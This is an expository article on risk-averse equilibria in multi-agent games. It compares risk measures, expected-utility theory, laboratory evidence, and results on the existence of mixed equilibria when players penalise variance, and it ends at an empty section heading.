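# Risk-averse equilibria in multi-agent games

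## Games, Nash equilibrium and ways of measuring risk

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its central concept is the equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the standard theory, each player cares only about average reward, so a guaranteed 10 is worth the same as an even chance of 0 or 20. In a risk-averse equilibrium, each player will also give up some average reward to reduce uncertainty. Economists came to the subject by studying how people behave, and computer scientists have taken it up for learning programs that may share a road or a market with others whose behaviour they cannot predict.

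### Matrix games and Nash equilibrium

A game in matrix form has a set of players, a finite list of actions for each player, and a reward for every player at every combination of actions. The players choose their actions simultaneously. A two-player game can be written as a table. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems* (Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues, 2022) describes two cars on a two-way road, each behind a slow tractor. A driver who stays in lane arrives late. A driver who overtakes arrives early, unless the other driver also overtakes, in which case they block the road and both lose a great deal of time. In each cell of the table, the row driver's reward comes first.

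| | Other stays in lane | Other overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay in lane** | 5, 5 | 0, 20 |
| **Overtake** | 20, 0 | −50, −50 |

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. The expected reward of a strategy is its average reward over all the randomness in the game. A best response maximises a player's objective given the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, the objective is expected reward and each player's strategy is a best response to the others. Nash proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium, provided that players may use mixed strategies.

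The overtaking game has two equilibria in pure strategies, and in each of them one driver overtakes while the other stays. If the other driver stays, overtaking gives a payoff of 20 and staying gives 5. If the other driver overtakes, staying gives 0 and overtaking gives −50. The fairest outcome, in which both stay, is not an equilibrium because either driver could gain 15 by overtaking instead.

There is a third equilibrium, in which both drivers mix. Let p be the probability that the row driver overtakes and q the probability that the other does. Staying earns the row driver 5 − 5q on average and overtaking earns 20 − 70q, so the driver's expected reward is

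(1 − p)(5 − 5q) + p(20 − 70q).

For any fixed q, this is a straight line in p. If overtaking has the higher average, the best p is 1; if staying does, the best p is 0. A p in between can be a best response only when the two averages are equal, and then every p is equally good. The same holds in any matrix game, because the reward of a mixture is a weighted average of the rewards of its actions, and that average can equal the maximum only if every action used earns the maximum. A player that mixes in a Nash equilibrium must therefore be indifferent between all the actions it uses.

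Setting 5 − 5q equal to 20 − 70q gives q = 3/13, or about 23 per cent, and by symmetry p is the same. Each driver then earns 50/13 on average, or about 3.85, which is less than the 5 each would get if both stayed. They block the road about one time in nineteen.

In this equilibrium, each driver's probability is the one that makes the other driver indifferent, so neither has a positive reason to randomize in that proportion, or at all. This is harmless if players care only about averages, but it may not be if they dislike uncertainty. A measure of risk is seldom linear in a player's own probabilities, and when it isn't, the argument about weighted averages fails.

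### Four measures of risk

A driver who cares only about the average will overtake whenever the chance of meeting the other car is below 3/13. That is a high chance of losing 50 to accept for a gain of 15. The usual way to model a more careful driver is to change the objective to

expected reward − γ × risk,

where γ, the risk weight, is zero for a risk-neutral player and grows with the player's caution. A risk-averse equilibrium is then a profile in which each strategy is a best response under this objective. What remains is to decide what "risk" is.

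One gamble can illustrate all the candidate risk measures. A driver overtakes when there is a one-in-ten chance that the other driver pulls out. The reward R is 20 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, so its mean is 13.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Here it is 0.9 × 7² + 0.1 × 63² = 441. Staying in lane against the same driver has a mean of 4.5 and a variance of only 2.25. A player with a variance penalty therefore compares 13 − 441γ with 4.5 − 2.25γ, and stays in lane once γ exceeds about 0.019. This threshold looks small because variance is in squared units. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred, so interpreting a value of γ requires knowing the scale of the rewards.

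The lower partial moment measures only shortfalls below a threshold τ. It is the average of max(0, τ − R)^d, so rewards above τ add nothing, and a higher power d gives more weight to large shortfalls relative to small ones. With τ = 0 and d = 2, the gamble's lower partial moment is 0.1 × 50² = 250. The threshold is a modelling choice. *Downside Risk-Aware Equilibria for Strategic Decision-Making* (Slumbers, Evans and colleagues, 2024) suggests a historical average, the expected reward of a random strategy or a risk-free rate of return. (The paper's formula also divides by the number of actions, which only rescales γ.) If τ is the mean and d is 2, the measure is the semivariance, the part of the variance that comes from below-average outcomes. For this gamble, the semivariance is 396.9 of the total variance of 441.

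Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst fifth. In this gamble, the blocked road makes up half of the worst fifth and the ordinary good result makes up the other half, so the CVaR is (−50 + 20)/2 = −15. CVaR equals the mean when the fraction includes all outcomes, and it falls to the worst case, −50, as the fraction shrinks.

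Entropic risk is (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], where E stands for the average. A negative β makes the player risk-averse, because the exponential magnifies bad outcomes, and a positive β makes the player risk-seeking. As β approaches zero, the formula approaches the mean. At β = −0.01 the gamble is worth about 10.3. Sign conventions vary, and *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers* (Liang, Mohammadi and Zhang, 2026), for example, uses a positive β for a risk-averse player.

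CVaR and entropic risk are values of the gamble, in the same units as reward, whereas variance and the lower partial moment are penalties to subtract from the mean. CVaR and entropic risk fit the objective above if the penalty is the gap between the mean and the measure. This gap is 28 for CVaR and about 2.7 for entropic risk. With γ = 1, the objective then equals the measure, and in many papers the players maximise the measure directly.

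Both measures can also be interpreted as pessimism about probabilities. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) relies on a theorem about a broad class called convex risk measures. Under any such measure, a player behaves as if an imaginary adversary could shift the probabilities against it, subject to a penalty that grows with the size of the shift. For entropic risk at β = −0.01, the adversary raises the chance of a blocked road from 10 to about 18 per cent. This lowers the average reward to 7.2, and adding the adversary's penalty of 3.1 gives the 10.3 above. For CVaR over the worst fifth, the adversary can multiply any probability by up to five without penalty, so it raises the chance of a blocked road to 50 per cent. For these measures, risk aversion is mathematically equivalent to caution about a wrong forecast of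 the other players.

### Three sources of uncertainty

In the earlier gamble, all the uncertainty came from the other driver. In general, a player's reward can vary for three reasons. The player may choose its own actions at random. The other players may be unpredictable, because they randomize or make mistakes, which is strategic risk. Chance events outside anyone's control, such as ice on the road or a fall in the price of an asset, may also change the reward, which is environmental risk. Slumbers and colleagues represent environmental risk as a random state of the world. Each state has a known probability and its own table of rewards.

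Expected reward is the same in all three cases because the order of averaging doesn't matter, but measured risk depends on that order. Suppose a driver overtakes with probability 3/13 against someone who is certain to stay. The reward is 20 if the driver overtakes and 5 otherwise, so its variance is about 40, all due to the driver's own random choice. If we average over that choice before measuring risk, the reward is a constant 8.46 and the variance is zero. A theory of risk-averse play has to choose between these two calculations, and the choice affects whether equilibria exist and what they are.

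### The stag hunt and three kinds of dominance

Many of the arguments about risk and cooperation concern the stag hunt, a game in which, unlike in overtaking, the players want to do the same thing. Two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. The rewards here come from an example in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026).

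| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **Hunt hare** | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player hunts hare with probability 2/5. Since the theory allows either pure equilibrium, people have looked for reasons to pick one.

The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant because it pays each hunter 4, while the hare equilibrium pays each 3. The hare equilibrium is the maximin equilibrium because hare pays at least 2, while stag can pay 0. It is also risk-dominant, a term from the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. In a symmetric two-action game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better on average against a partner equally likely to choose either action. Here hare averages 2.5 and stag averages 2.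 Risk dominance can also be determined from the basin of attraction of stag, which is the highest probability of the partner hunting hare at which stag is still a best response. The basin here is 0.4, and stag would be risk-dominant if it were above one half.

Despite its name, risk dominance does not take risk aversion into account. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) defines the risk-dominant action explicitly as the *risk-neutral* best response to a fifty-fifty opponent. If the reward for a joint stag hunt rises from 4 to 6, stag averages 3 against such an opponent and becomes risk-dominant, with a basin of 4/7, while hare keeps the better worst case. But stag has a variance of 9 against this opponent and hare a variance of 0.25, so a hunter with a variance penalty prefers hare once γ exceeds about 0.06. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in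 *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, note more generally that the basin of stag is smaller for risk-averse players. A result that risk-averse agents reach the risk-dominant equilibrium is therefore specific to the games studied, and one should check whether that equilibrium is also the maximin equilibrium.

Experiments on people also suggest keeping the two ideas apart. Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 subjects, and ran a new one in which each subject faced sixteen stag hunts per round. People hunted stag more often when its basin was larger. Risk dominance by itself predicted play poorly. In the pooled games where the basin of stag lay between 0.1 and 0.5, the share hunting stag in the eighth round ranged from zero to 90 per cent. In some sessions, subjects won chances at a fixed prize, a procedure meant to make them risk-neutral,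 but this made no difference to play. Doubt about one another, rather than a distaste for gambles, seems to have driven their choices, although the procedure would not work on someone who dislikes swings in the winnings themselves. In *To Catch a Stag*, Jagau (2024) found that payoff dominance and risk dominance independently affect people's choices.

### Where the theories part

Some dispute that the objective needs a penalty, because in classical decision theory the payoffs in a game's table are supposed to reflect how much each player wants or dreads each outcome, including when the outcome is a gamble. If −50 already includes the driver's fear of a blocked road, subtracting a further penalty counts that fear twice.

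Researchers who favor a risk penalty disagree about whose randomness it should cover. If it covers the randomness of a player's own mixed strategy, the player may prefer not to mix. Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, pointed out that an equilibrium that requires mixing can then fail to exist, and Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010), in *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*, showed that under risk aversion almost all games have no mixed equilibrium. One solution is to penalize only the randomness that the player does not control. Slumbers and colleagues do this in their risk-averse equilibrium (RAE), where the penalty is the variance that other players cause.

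Variance also counts unusually good outcomes as risk. If the prize in the gamble of 20 or −50 rises to 200, with the loss and the odds unchanged, the mean rises from 13 to 175, but the variance rises from 441 to 5,625. Any player whose γ is above about 0.03 then ranks the gamble with the larger prize below the one with the smaller prize. The lower partial moment with τ = 0 stays at 250. This is the attraction of the downside risk-aware equilibrium (DRAE), in which players are penalized only for shortfalls.

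## The view that risk attitudes belong inside the payoffs

A penalty for risk may count a player's risk aversion twice, depending on what the payoffs in a game's table represent. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, defined these payoffs by a person's choices between gambles.

### Finding the right number

Suppose a driver assigns a utility of 20 to arriving early and 5 to arriving late. We can find the utility of a blocked road by offering the driver a choice between arriving late for certain and a gamble that ends in either an early arrival or a blocked road. If the driver is indifferent when the chance of a blocked road is 3/14, or about 21 per cent, the blocked road has a utility of −50, because (11/14) × 20 − (3/14) × 50 = 5.

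Few drivers are that bold. A driver who would tolerate only a 5 per cent chance of a blocked road has a utility of −280 for it, since 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 280 is also 5. So if −50 seems to understate how bad a blocked road is, the number is wrong, rather than the theory. Changing it to −280 also makes the drivers more careful. In the mixed equilibrium of the overtaking game, each driver's probability of overtaking falls from 23 per cent to about 5 per cent, and they block the road about one time in 387 instead of one in 19.

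Risk aversion about money works in the same way. If $0 has a utility of zero, someone who is indifferent between a certain $25 and an even chance of $0 or $100 gets half as much utility from $25 as from $100. One utility function that fits these preferences is the square root of the dollar amount. It is concave, meaning each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, and a player with such a utility function turns down fair bets.

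Nash's existence theorem still holds when risk attitudes are included in the payoffs. His proof requires each player's objective to be continuous in all players' probabilities and linear in the player's own. Expected utility meets both conditions, however curved the utility function is, because the function only changes the payoffs in the payoff table.

### The independence axiom

Von Neumann and Morgenstern justified maximising an average payoff by arguing that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions behaves as if doing so. Crawford lists the conditions as completeness (the player can compare any two gambles), transitivity, continuity and independence. The first three guarantee only that some continuous function of the probabilities ranks the gambles, and independence makes that function linear.

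Independence requires that, for any gambles A, B and C and any positive probability p, a player likes A at least as much as B if and only if they like "A with probability p, otherwise C" at least as much as "B with probability p, otherwise C". The reasoning is that C is equally likely whichever the player chooses, so it should not affect the choice.

A player with a variance penalty violates this axiom. Let γ be 0.04, let A be a certain 5, and let B be an even chance of 0 or 20. A is worth 5. B has a mean of 10 and a variance of 100, so it is worth 10 − 4 = 6, and the player prefers B. Now suppose the player must choose before a coin toss, and gets nothing if the coin lands heads and the chosen option if it lands tails. Choosing A now means an even chance of 0 or 5, which is worth 2.5 − 0.25 = 2.25. Choosing B means a one-in-four chance of 20, which is worth 5 − 3 = 2. The player therefore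 chooses A, but would prefer B once the coin has landed tails.

The reversal happens because variance involves the square of the mean, so it does not change linearly with the probabilities. A variance penalty can also lead a player to choose a dominated action, which an increasing utility function never does.

Real people violate independence as well. In an experiment that Crawford describes, Coombs and Huang asked people to rank two gambles and a random mixture of the two. In 45 per cent of cases the rankings were inconsistent with linear preferences. Of these violations, 59 per cent pointed to a taste for mixing and 41 per cent to a distaste for it. This counts against expected utility as a description of how people choose, but someone who defends it as a standard of good decision-making can say that those subjects chose badly.

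### How concave utility moves equilibria

In a pure equilibrium, each player compares payoffs that are certain, because the other player's action is fixed. Applying a strictly increasing function to the payoffs preserves these comparisons, so making players more risk-averse in this way neither creates nor destroys a pure equilibrium.

Mixed equilibria do move, but in an unexpected place. In the following game, Row wants to match and Column wants to avoid a match.

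| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **D** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let q be the probability that Column plays L. Row is indifferent between U and D when 9q = 1 − q, so q = 0.10. If Row's utility is the square root of the payoff, the 9 becomes a 3 and the condition becomes 3q = 1 − q, so q = 0.25. Row still plays each action half the time, because that mix keeps Column indifferent and Column's payoffs have not changed. Row's risk aversion thus changes only Column's strategy. Row's average winnings rise from 0.9 to 1.5, because Column has to play L more often to make a risk-averse Row willing to play U.

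The same logic leads to an odd conclusion about law enforcement. Beggs (2021), in *Games with Second-Order Expected Utility*, discusses a game in which motorists decide whether to speed and the police decide whether to enforce the limit. In the mixed equilibrium, a higher fine does not change how often motorists speed and only allows the police to enforce the limit less often.

Concave utility also affects which actions a rational player might choose. Suppose Row has three actions. The first pays 10 against L and 0 against R, the second pays 0 against L and 10 against R, and the third pays 4 against either. A risk-neutral player would never choose the third, because tossing a coin between the other two pays 5 on average whatever Column does. With square-root utility, the coin toss has an expected utility of about 1.58 and the third action has a utility of 2, so the third becomes the best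 response to a Column player who is equally likely to play L or R.

An action is rationalisable if it survives the repeated deletion of actions that some mixture strictly dominates. *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior* (Weinstein, 2016) proves that a concave transformation of payoffs never removes an action from the rationalisable set, and that a convex one never adds any. This is because a bolder player prefers a mixture to a certain payoff whenever a more cautious player does, so any mixture that dominates an action for the cautious player also dominates it for the bolder one. So if we learn that players are more risk-averse, we can rule out less about what they will do.

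Weinstein also examined extreme risk attitudes, and found that in almost all two-player games every Nash equilibrium is then close to pure. To see why, change Row's payoff at (D, L) from 0 to 0.5, so that only U risks the worst outcome. For an extremely risk-averse Row, the gap between 0 and everything else dwarfs the other gaps, and Row will consider U only if Column is nearly certain to play L. (The original table is an exception because D also risks a 0.)

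Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *The comparative statics of dominance*, identified exactly which changes to the payoffs can never remove an undominated action, whatever the game. Apart from some degenerate cases, the change must apply an increasing concave function to the payoffs against each of the opponent's actions separately. The functions can differ, so a player may become much more cautious about payoffs against L than against R, but the new payoff against L must not depend on the old payoff against R. A penalty on the spread of rewards across the opponent's actions depends on payoffs against more than one action, so it is not guaranteed to preserve undominated actions.

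### Laboratory tests

Jack Ochs ran the game with a prize of 9 as an experiment in 1995, along with versions in which Row's prize at (U, L) was 1 or 4. Each game had sixteen subjects, who kept the same role and met random partners for 56 to 64 rounds. Column players chose L 25.8 per cent of the time when the prize was 9 and 33.6 per cent when it was 4. Square-root utility implies similar rates, 25 and 33.3 per cent, while risk neutrality implies 10 and 20 per cent.

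On this view, Row players should choose U half the time whatever their utility function, but they chose it 54.2 per cent of the time when the prize was 4 and 59.5 per cent when it was 9. Concave utility alone therefore cannot explain why people respond to their own payoffs.

A further difficulty is that paying subjects in chances at a fixed prize may not remove their risk aversion. Ochs paid his subjects this way, as in some of the stag hunt sessions, so their choices should have looked risk-neutral. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, conclude that the procedure failed. A later experiment by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber, with cash payoffs in the same proportions, supports their conclusion. When Row's larger payoff was nine times the other, Row players chose U 64 per cent of the time and Column players chose L 24 per cent of the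 time.

One explanation of Row's behaviour is that people make mistakes, and make fewer of them when a mistake would lose them more. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses an action with a probability proportional to exp(λ × its expected utility), calculated against opponents who are equally prone to error. A high λ means few errors. A larger prize makes U more attractive, so Row chooses it more often. But the effect is too strong if players are assumed to be risk-neutral. Beggs fitted this risk-neutral model to the cash experiment and obtained 72 per cent for U and 12 per cent for L.

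Goeree and colleagues designed a game to separate caution from error. Payoffs are in cents, and each player has a safe action (U for Row, L for Column) and a risky one.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| **D** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

Risk-neutral players who make errors of this kind can never choose L more than half the time. If they did, D would pay Row more than U, and Row would choose D more than half the time. R would then pay Column more than L, so Column would choose R more than half the time, which is a contradiction. The experiment had six sessions of ten to twelve students, who each played ten rounds with random partners. Column players chose L 65 per cent of the time overall, and more than half the time in every session, so error without risk aversion cannot explain the results.

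Concave utility without error does no better here than in Ochs's game. With square-root utility, Column chooses L 65 per cent of the time in the Nash equilibrium, exactly as observed, but Row chooses U 35 per cent of the time, compared with the observed 47 per cent.

Goeree and colleagues therefore combined the two, with a utility of x^(1 − r) for a payoff of x, where r is zero for a risk-neutral player and 0.5 for square-root utility. They estimated r as 0.42 in Ochs's games, 0.43 in the cash version and 0.44 in their own game. The combined model matches both frequencies in their game almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence, because the model has two adjustable parameters and only two numbers to match. The same subjects' choices in ten pairs of lotteries, with the same payoffs as the game, provided a better test. These choices gave an r of 0.31, and a model that takes both r and the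 error rate from them comes close to how people played the game. The model's weakness is that estimates of the error rate differ by a factor of fifteen between experiments. Goeree and colleagues suspect that differences in payoff scales, subjects and procedures are the reason.

Beggs explains the same data without errors, by giving people a different attitude to risk from the opponent. Under second-order expected utility, a player maximises

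Σⱼ qⱼ U(Σᵢ pᵢ aᵢⱼ),

where pᵢ is the player's probability of action i, qⱼ is the opponent's probability of action j, and aᵢⱼ is the payoff. The player first averages over its own mixing, and then applies a concave function U to what remains uncertain. Mixing becomes a hedge against the opponent, like holding two assets whose prices move in opposite directions, so a player may want to mix even when one action has the higher average. A larger prize then makes Row put more weight on U, provided that Row is not too risk-averse. With the single parameter r = 0.43, the model gives 61.2 per cent for U and 25.8 per cent for L in Ochs's game with the prize of 9, compared with 59.5 and 25.8 per cent in the data.

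All these games expose players to a lot of risk. Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, tested a wider range of twelve games with 864 students in Bonn. Each student played one game for 200 rounds. In six of the games, the two players' payoffs have a constant sum. Each of the other six is one of these games with a constant added to Row's payoffs when Column plays R, and to Column's payoffs when Row plays U. These additions don't depend on the player's own action, so they are irrelevant to a risk-neutral player, but they matter to a player with concave utility because they raise some low payoffs to a range where differences matter less.

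The table compares the models in three of the games. Each cell gives the percentage share of U, then of L. Beggs fitted the last three models to each experiment's data.

| | Cash version of Ochs's game | Game of Goeree and colleagues | First game of Selten and Chmura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 64, 24 | 47, 65 | 8, 69 |
| Nash, risk-neutral | 50, 10 | 53, 47 | 9, 91 |
| Nash, square-root utility | 50, 25 | 35, 65 | 11, 95 |
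| Quantal response, risk-neutral | 72, 12 | 53, 47 | 4, 63 |
| Quantal response, risk-averse | 65, 26 | 47, 65 | 4, 61 |
| Second-order expected utility | 61, 25 | 42, 63 | 9, 91 |

In Selten and Chmura's first game, concave utility makes the prediction worse. Column players chose L far less often than in the risk-neutral equilibrium, but square-root utility predicts that they choose it more often. The same happens in all six constant-sum games. Second-order expected utility doesn't help either, because it coincides with the risk-neutral equilibrium in constant-sum games. The equilibrium mix gives a player the same average payoff whatever the opponent does, so the opponent's choice creates no risk for the player to avoid. Errors explain Column's behaviour better, because Row plays so close to equilibrium that Column loses little by choosing the wrong action.

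Adding risk aversion to the quantal response model only slightly improves its fit across the twelve games, with an r of 0.16. But play differed significantly within four of the six pairs of games, which should not happen if people are risk-neutral and merely make errors. None of the three models Beggs fitted could explain all twelve games with constant parameters.

Selten and Chmura favoured a different model, impulse balance equilibrium, in which players shift towards the action that would have paid more last time and count losses double. They ranked it first of five, with quantal response fourth and Nash last. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, corrected errors in Selten and Chmura's calculations and found that Nash fitted worst and the other four about equally well. On data from earlier experiments, the other non-Nash models did better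 than impulse balance once they too included an aversion to losses. In their reply, *Stationary concepts for experimental 2 X 2 games*, Selten, Chmura and Goerg maintain that impulse balance does at least as well as quantal response. Either way, people's caution may come partly from disliking losses, which a smooth concave function of money doesn't capture.

### The reply from those who want a penalty

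Researchers who add a penalty can accept most of the classical argument but deny that it applies to their agents. The rewards of a learning program are rarely von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. A designer usually writes them in convenient units, such as minutes or dollars, and may choose −50 for a blocked road simply because it looks bad enough, without asking which gambles that number implies. Calibrating every outcome in a large game would require many questions about gambles, whereas a penalty needs one weight. Mazumdar and colleagues take a similar approach, applying a risk measure to rewards they take as given. They cite the finding that caution and error are both necessary to explain human play, and they fit their equilibrium, RQE, to the same human data.

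A separate weight is also easier to inspect. If a table shows −280 for a blocked road, a reader can't tell whether the accident is severe or the driver is risk-averse. With −50 and an explicit γ, a reader can see how much average reward the agent gives up for safety, and can adjust γ without changing the rewards.

This is a good argument for keeping caution visible, but it doesn't require abandoning expected utility. The exponent r is also a single number that a designer can adjust openly. Some of the penalties are equivalent to expected utility if they cover all the randomness in the game. Maximising entropic risk with a negative β is the same as maximising the average of the concave utility function −exp(βR). The lower partial moment with a fixed threshold is also an average, so subtracting it is the same as changing the payoffs in the table. With τ = 0, d = 2 and γ = 0.02, the penalty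 turns −50 into −100 and leaves every positive reward unchanged. But no change to the individual payoffs can reproduce variance or CVaR.

Rewriting the payoffs also cannot distinguish between sources of risk. A payoff table gives a player one number for each outcome, whether the outcome came from the player's own coin toss or the opponent's. If people do treat the two differently, as Beggs's results for the riskier games suggest, or if a designer wants an agent to do so, the difference has to go into the objective.

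## The view that a player's own randomness counts as risk

The simplest risk penalty treats all sources of risk alike. The player computes the probability of each reward, including the effects of its own mixing and everyone else's, and subtracts γ times the variance of this distribution from the expected reward. Investors often judge portfolios this way. The argument for this penalty is that a loss is equally bad whatever caused it, so a driver who fears a blocked road should fear it just as much when their own coin toss made them pull out. But a player with this objective never gains by randomizing, and many games have no equilibrium unless at least one player randomizes.

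### Why such a player avoids mixing

Hold the other players' strategies fixed, and suppose a player uses one strategy with probability λ and another with probability 1 − λ. The strategies have means m₁ and m₂ and variances v₁ and v₂. The mean of the mixture is the weighted average of m₁ and m₂, but its variance is

λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂ + λ(1 − λ)(m₁ − m₂)².

The last term is the variance that mixing adds. The value of the mixture is therefore the weighted average of the two strategies' separate values, minus γλ(1 − λ)(m₁ − m₂)². The second derivative of this objective with respect to λ is 2γ(m₁ − m₂)², which is never negative, so the objective is convex in λ and highest at λ = 0 or λ = 1. A player never needs to mix to play a best response, and if the means differ, any mixture is worse than the better of the two strategies.

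In the earlier driving example, where the other car has a one-in-ten chance of pulling out, overtaking and staying in lane are both worth 4.46 after the penalty when γ is about 0.0194. But their means differ (13 and 4.5), so a fifty-fifty mixture adds 18 to the variance and is worth only 4.11. Crawford notes that such a player would pay a fee to avoid randomising between options it likes equally.

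A player with a variance penalty can mix in equilibrium only if all the actions they use have the same mean and the same variance. If the means are equal, the extra term is zero, and if the variances are also equal, the player is indifferent between the actions and every mixture of them. The same conditions apply to a penalty on the standard deviation, but not to entropic risk or the lower partial moment with a fixed threshold. Those two measures amount to expected utility here, so Nash's theorem still applies.

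### Pure equilibria stay where they were

Suppose there is no environmental risk and everyone else plays a pure strategy. Each of the player's actions then gives a fixed reward, with zero variance. A mixture's mean can't exceed the largest of these rewards, and its variance can't be negative, so an action is a best response if and only if no other action gives a larger reward. This is true for every γ, including zero, so the pure equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria.

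In the overtaking game, both pure equilibria therefore remain, however cautious the drivers are. The mixed equilibrium disappears because overtaking has 196 times the variance of staying wherever the two have the same mean.

### Games with no equilibrium

Under this view, a game with no pure Nash equilibrium may have no equilibrium at all. In Crawford's example, Row wants to match and Column wants to avoid a match, with prizes of different sizes. With prizes of 1 and 2, the game looks like this.

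| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |

Let q be the probability that Column plays L. For Row to mix, U and D must have the same mean, which requires q = 2(1 − q), or q = 2/3. They must also have the same variance, and therefore the same average squared reward, which requires q = 4(1 − q), or q = 4/5. No q satisfies both, so Row never mixes. If Row plays a pure strategy, Column has a single best response, and Row would then want to switch. This argument depends only on Row's dislike of variance, so one risk-averse player is enough to remove the equilibrium. Fiat and Papadimitriou explain that as q rises, Row's best response jumps from D to U without passing through the mixtures in between, so it never meets Column's.

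Brautbar, Kearns and Syed (2010), in *Private and Third-Party Randomization in Risk-Sensitive Equilibrium Concepts*, proved that mixed equilibria are rare in general, not just missing from one specially chosen game. If we draw all the payoffs of a two-player game independently from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the game has no equilibrium in which either player mixes.

The proof works by counting equations. If one player uses k actions and the other uses no more than k, equal mean payoffs across the k actions give k − 1 equations. Together with the requirement that probabilities sum to one, these determine the opponent's mixed strategy. Equal average squared payoffs give another k − 1 equations, which determine it again. When the payoffs are random, the two solutions coincide with probability zero. (In Crawford's game they are 2/3 and 4/5.) The result holds even in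 zero-sum games, where both players face the same variance. Brautbar and colleagues found it counterintuitive that subtracting the same amount from both players' objectives eliminates nearly all the mixed equilibria.

Fiat and Papadimitriou's theorem covers games with any number of players, but it assumes that a player strictly dislikes mixing two actions whenever the actions lead to different distributions of reward. Variance doesn't meet this condition, because mixing two actions with equal means adds no variance, even if their distributions differ. Mavronicolas and Monien (2018) point this out in *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations* and rely on Brautbar and colleagues' theorem instead.

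If players do not mix, a game with no pure equilibrium has no equilibrium at all. Among random games with two players and two actions each, one in eight has no pure equilibrium. Fiat and Papadimitriou cite a result that this share approaches 1/e, or about 37 per cent, as games grow.

Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, but it keeps its mixed equilibrium when a player's own randomness counts as risk. Each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Against an opponent who shows each side half the time, both actions give an even chance of 1 or −1. The variance is 1, the maximum for rewards between −1 and 1, so the player's own coin toss can't add to it. Brautbar and colleagues call this variance "saturated". If one of the winning payoffs rises from 1 to 1.01, the two actions can no longer have equal means and equal variances,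 and the game has no equilibrium. Crawford cites a test by von Neumann and Morgenstern for equilibria of this kind, in which neither player can change the distribution of rewards. A two-player zero-sum game has one if and only if each payoff appears equally often in every row and in every column. Rock-paper-scissors meets this condition, but few other games do.

Deciding whether a given game has an equilibrium is also hard. Fiat and Papadimitriou offered a proof that this problem is NP-complete, which would place it in a large family of problems with no known fast general method. They acknowledged to Mavronicolas and Monien that the proof had gaps and errors. Mavronicolas and Monien then used a different method to prove that the problem is at least as hard as those in that family. Their result covers two-player games with any positive γ and a penalty on either variance or standard deviation.

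Their proof turns a logical formula into a game. The players can name truth values for the formula's variables, name a variable or a clause as a challenge, or play a version of Crawford's game. If some set of truth values satisfies the formula, both players can randomize evenly over those values. Each player's payoff is then the same in every outcome, so the randomness creates no risk. If no set of values satisfies the formula, a player can always gain by naming a clause that the current values violate, and Crawford's game has no equilibrium. A fast way to determine whether such games have equilibria would therefore also determine whether formulas can be satisfied.

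### Mixed strategies as beliefs

Crawford's solution drops the assumption that players randomize. A player usually knows what it will do, and only the others are uncertain. In an equilibrium in beliefs, the probabilities in a player's mixed strategy are the other players' beliefs about what it will do. Every action that the others think possible must be a best response to the player's own beliefs about them, and all players must know one another's beliefs.

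A player who dislikes mixing picks a single action and bears only the risk that comes from the other players. Each action is then worth its mean payoff minus γ times the variance of that payoff. Averaging these values with the beliefs as weights gives an objective that is linear in those probabilities, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. For these players, an equilibrium in beliefs is mathematically the same as an equilibrium under action-dependent risk aversion, in which a player applies the risk measure to each action separately and then averages over its own mixing.

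In the game with prizes of 1 and 2, let γ be 0.1. U is worth q − 0.1q(1 − q) to Row, and D is worth 2(1 − q) − 0.4q(1 − q). They are equal when q is about 0.644, so Row must believe that Column will play L with this probability. The same calculation for Column gives a belief of 0.688 that Row will play U. Both beliefs would be 2/3 if the players were risk-neutral. As with concave utility, each player's caution affects only the probabilities of the other player's actions.

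This solution predicts less than an ordinary equilibrium. It doesn't determine what either player does, since Row is content with either U or D. It also doesn't explain why Column should believe that Row chooses U with probability 0.688 rather than some other probability. One possible answer is that Column has met many Row players, of whom 68.8 per cent chose U.

The importance of the reinterpretation depends on γ. If the players in this example really tossed coins with these probabilities, each could gain by stopping, but only by about 0.0001, so for practical purposes their strategies are still an equilibrium. With γ = 1, however, Row could raise its objective from 0.10 to 0.18 by not mixing. Fiat and Papadimitriou report that in some versions of Crawford's game with γ = 1, whatever strategies the players use, at least one player can gain about a tenth of the game's total value by changing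 strategy. They suggest that such games may help to explain unstable behaviour, perhaps even in markets.

### Advice from a third party

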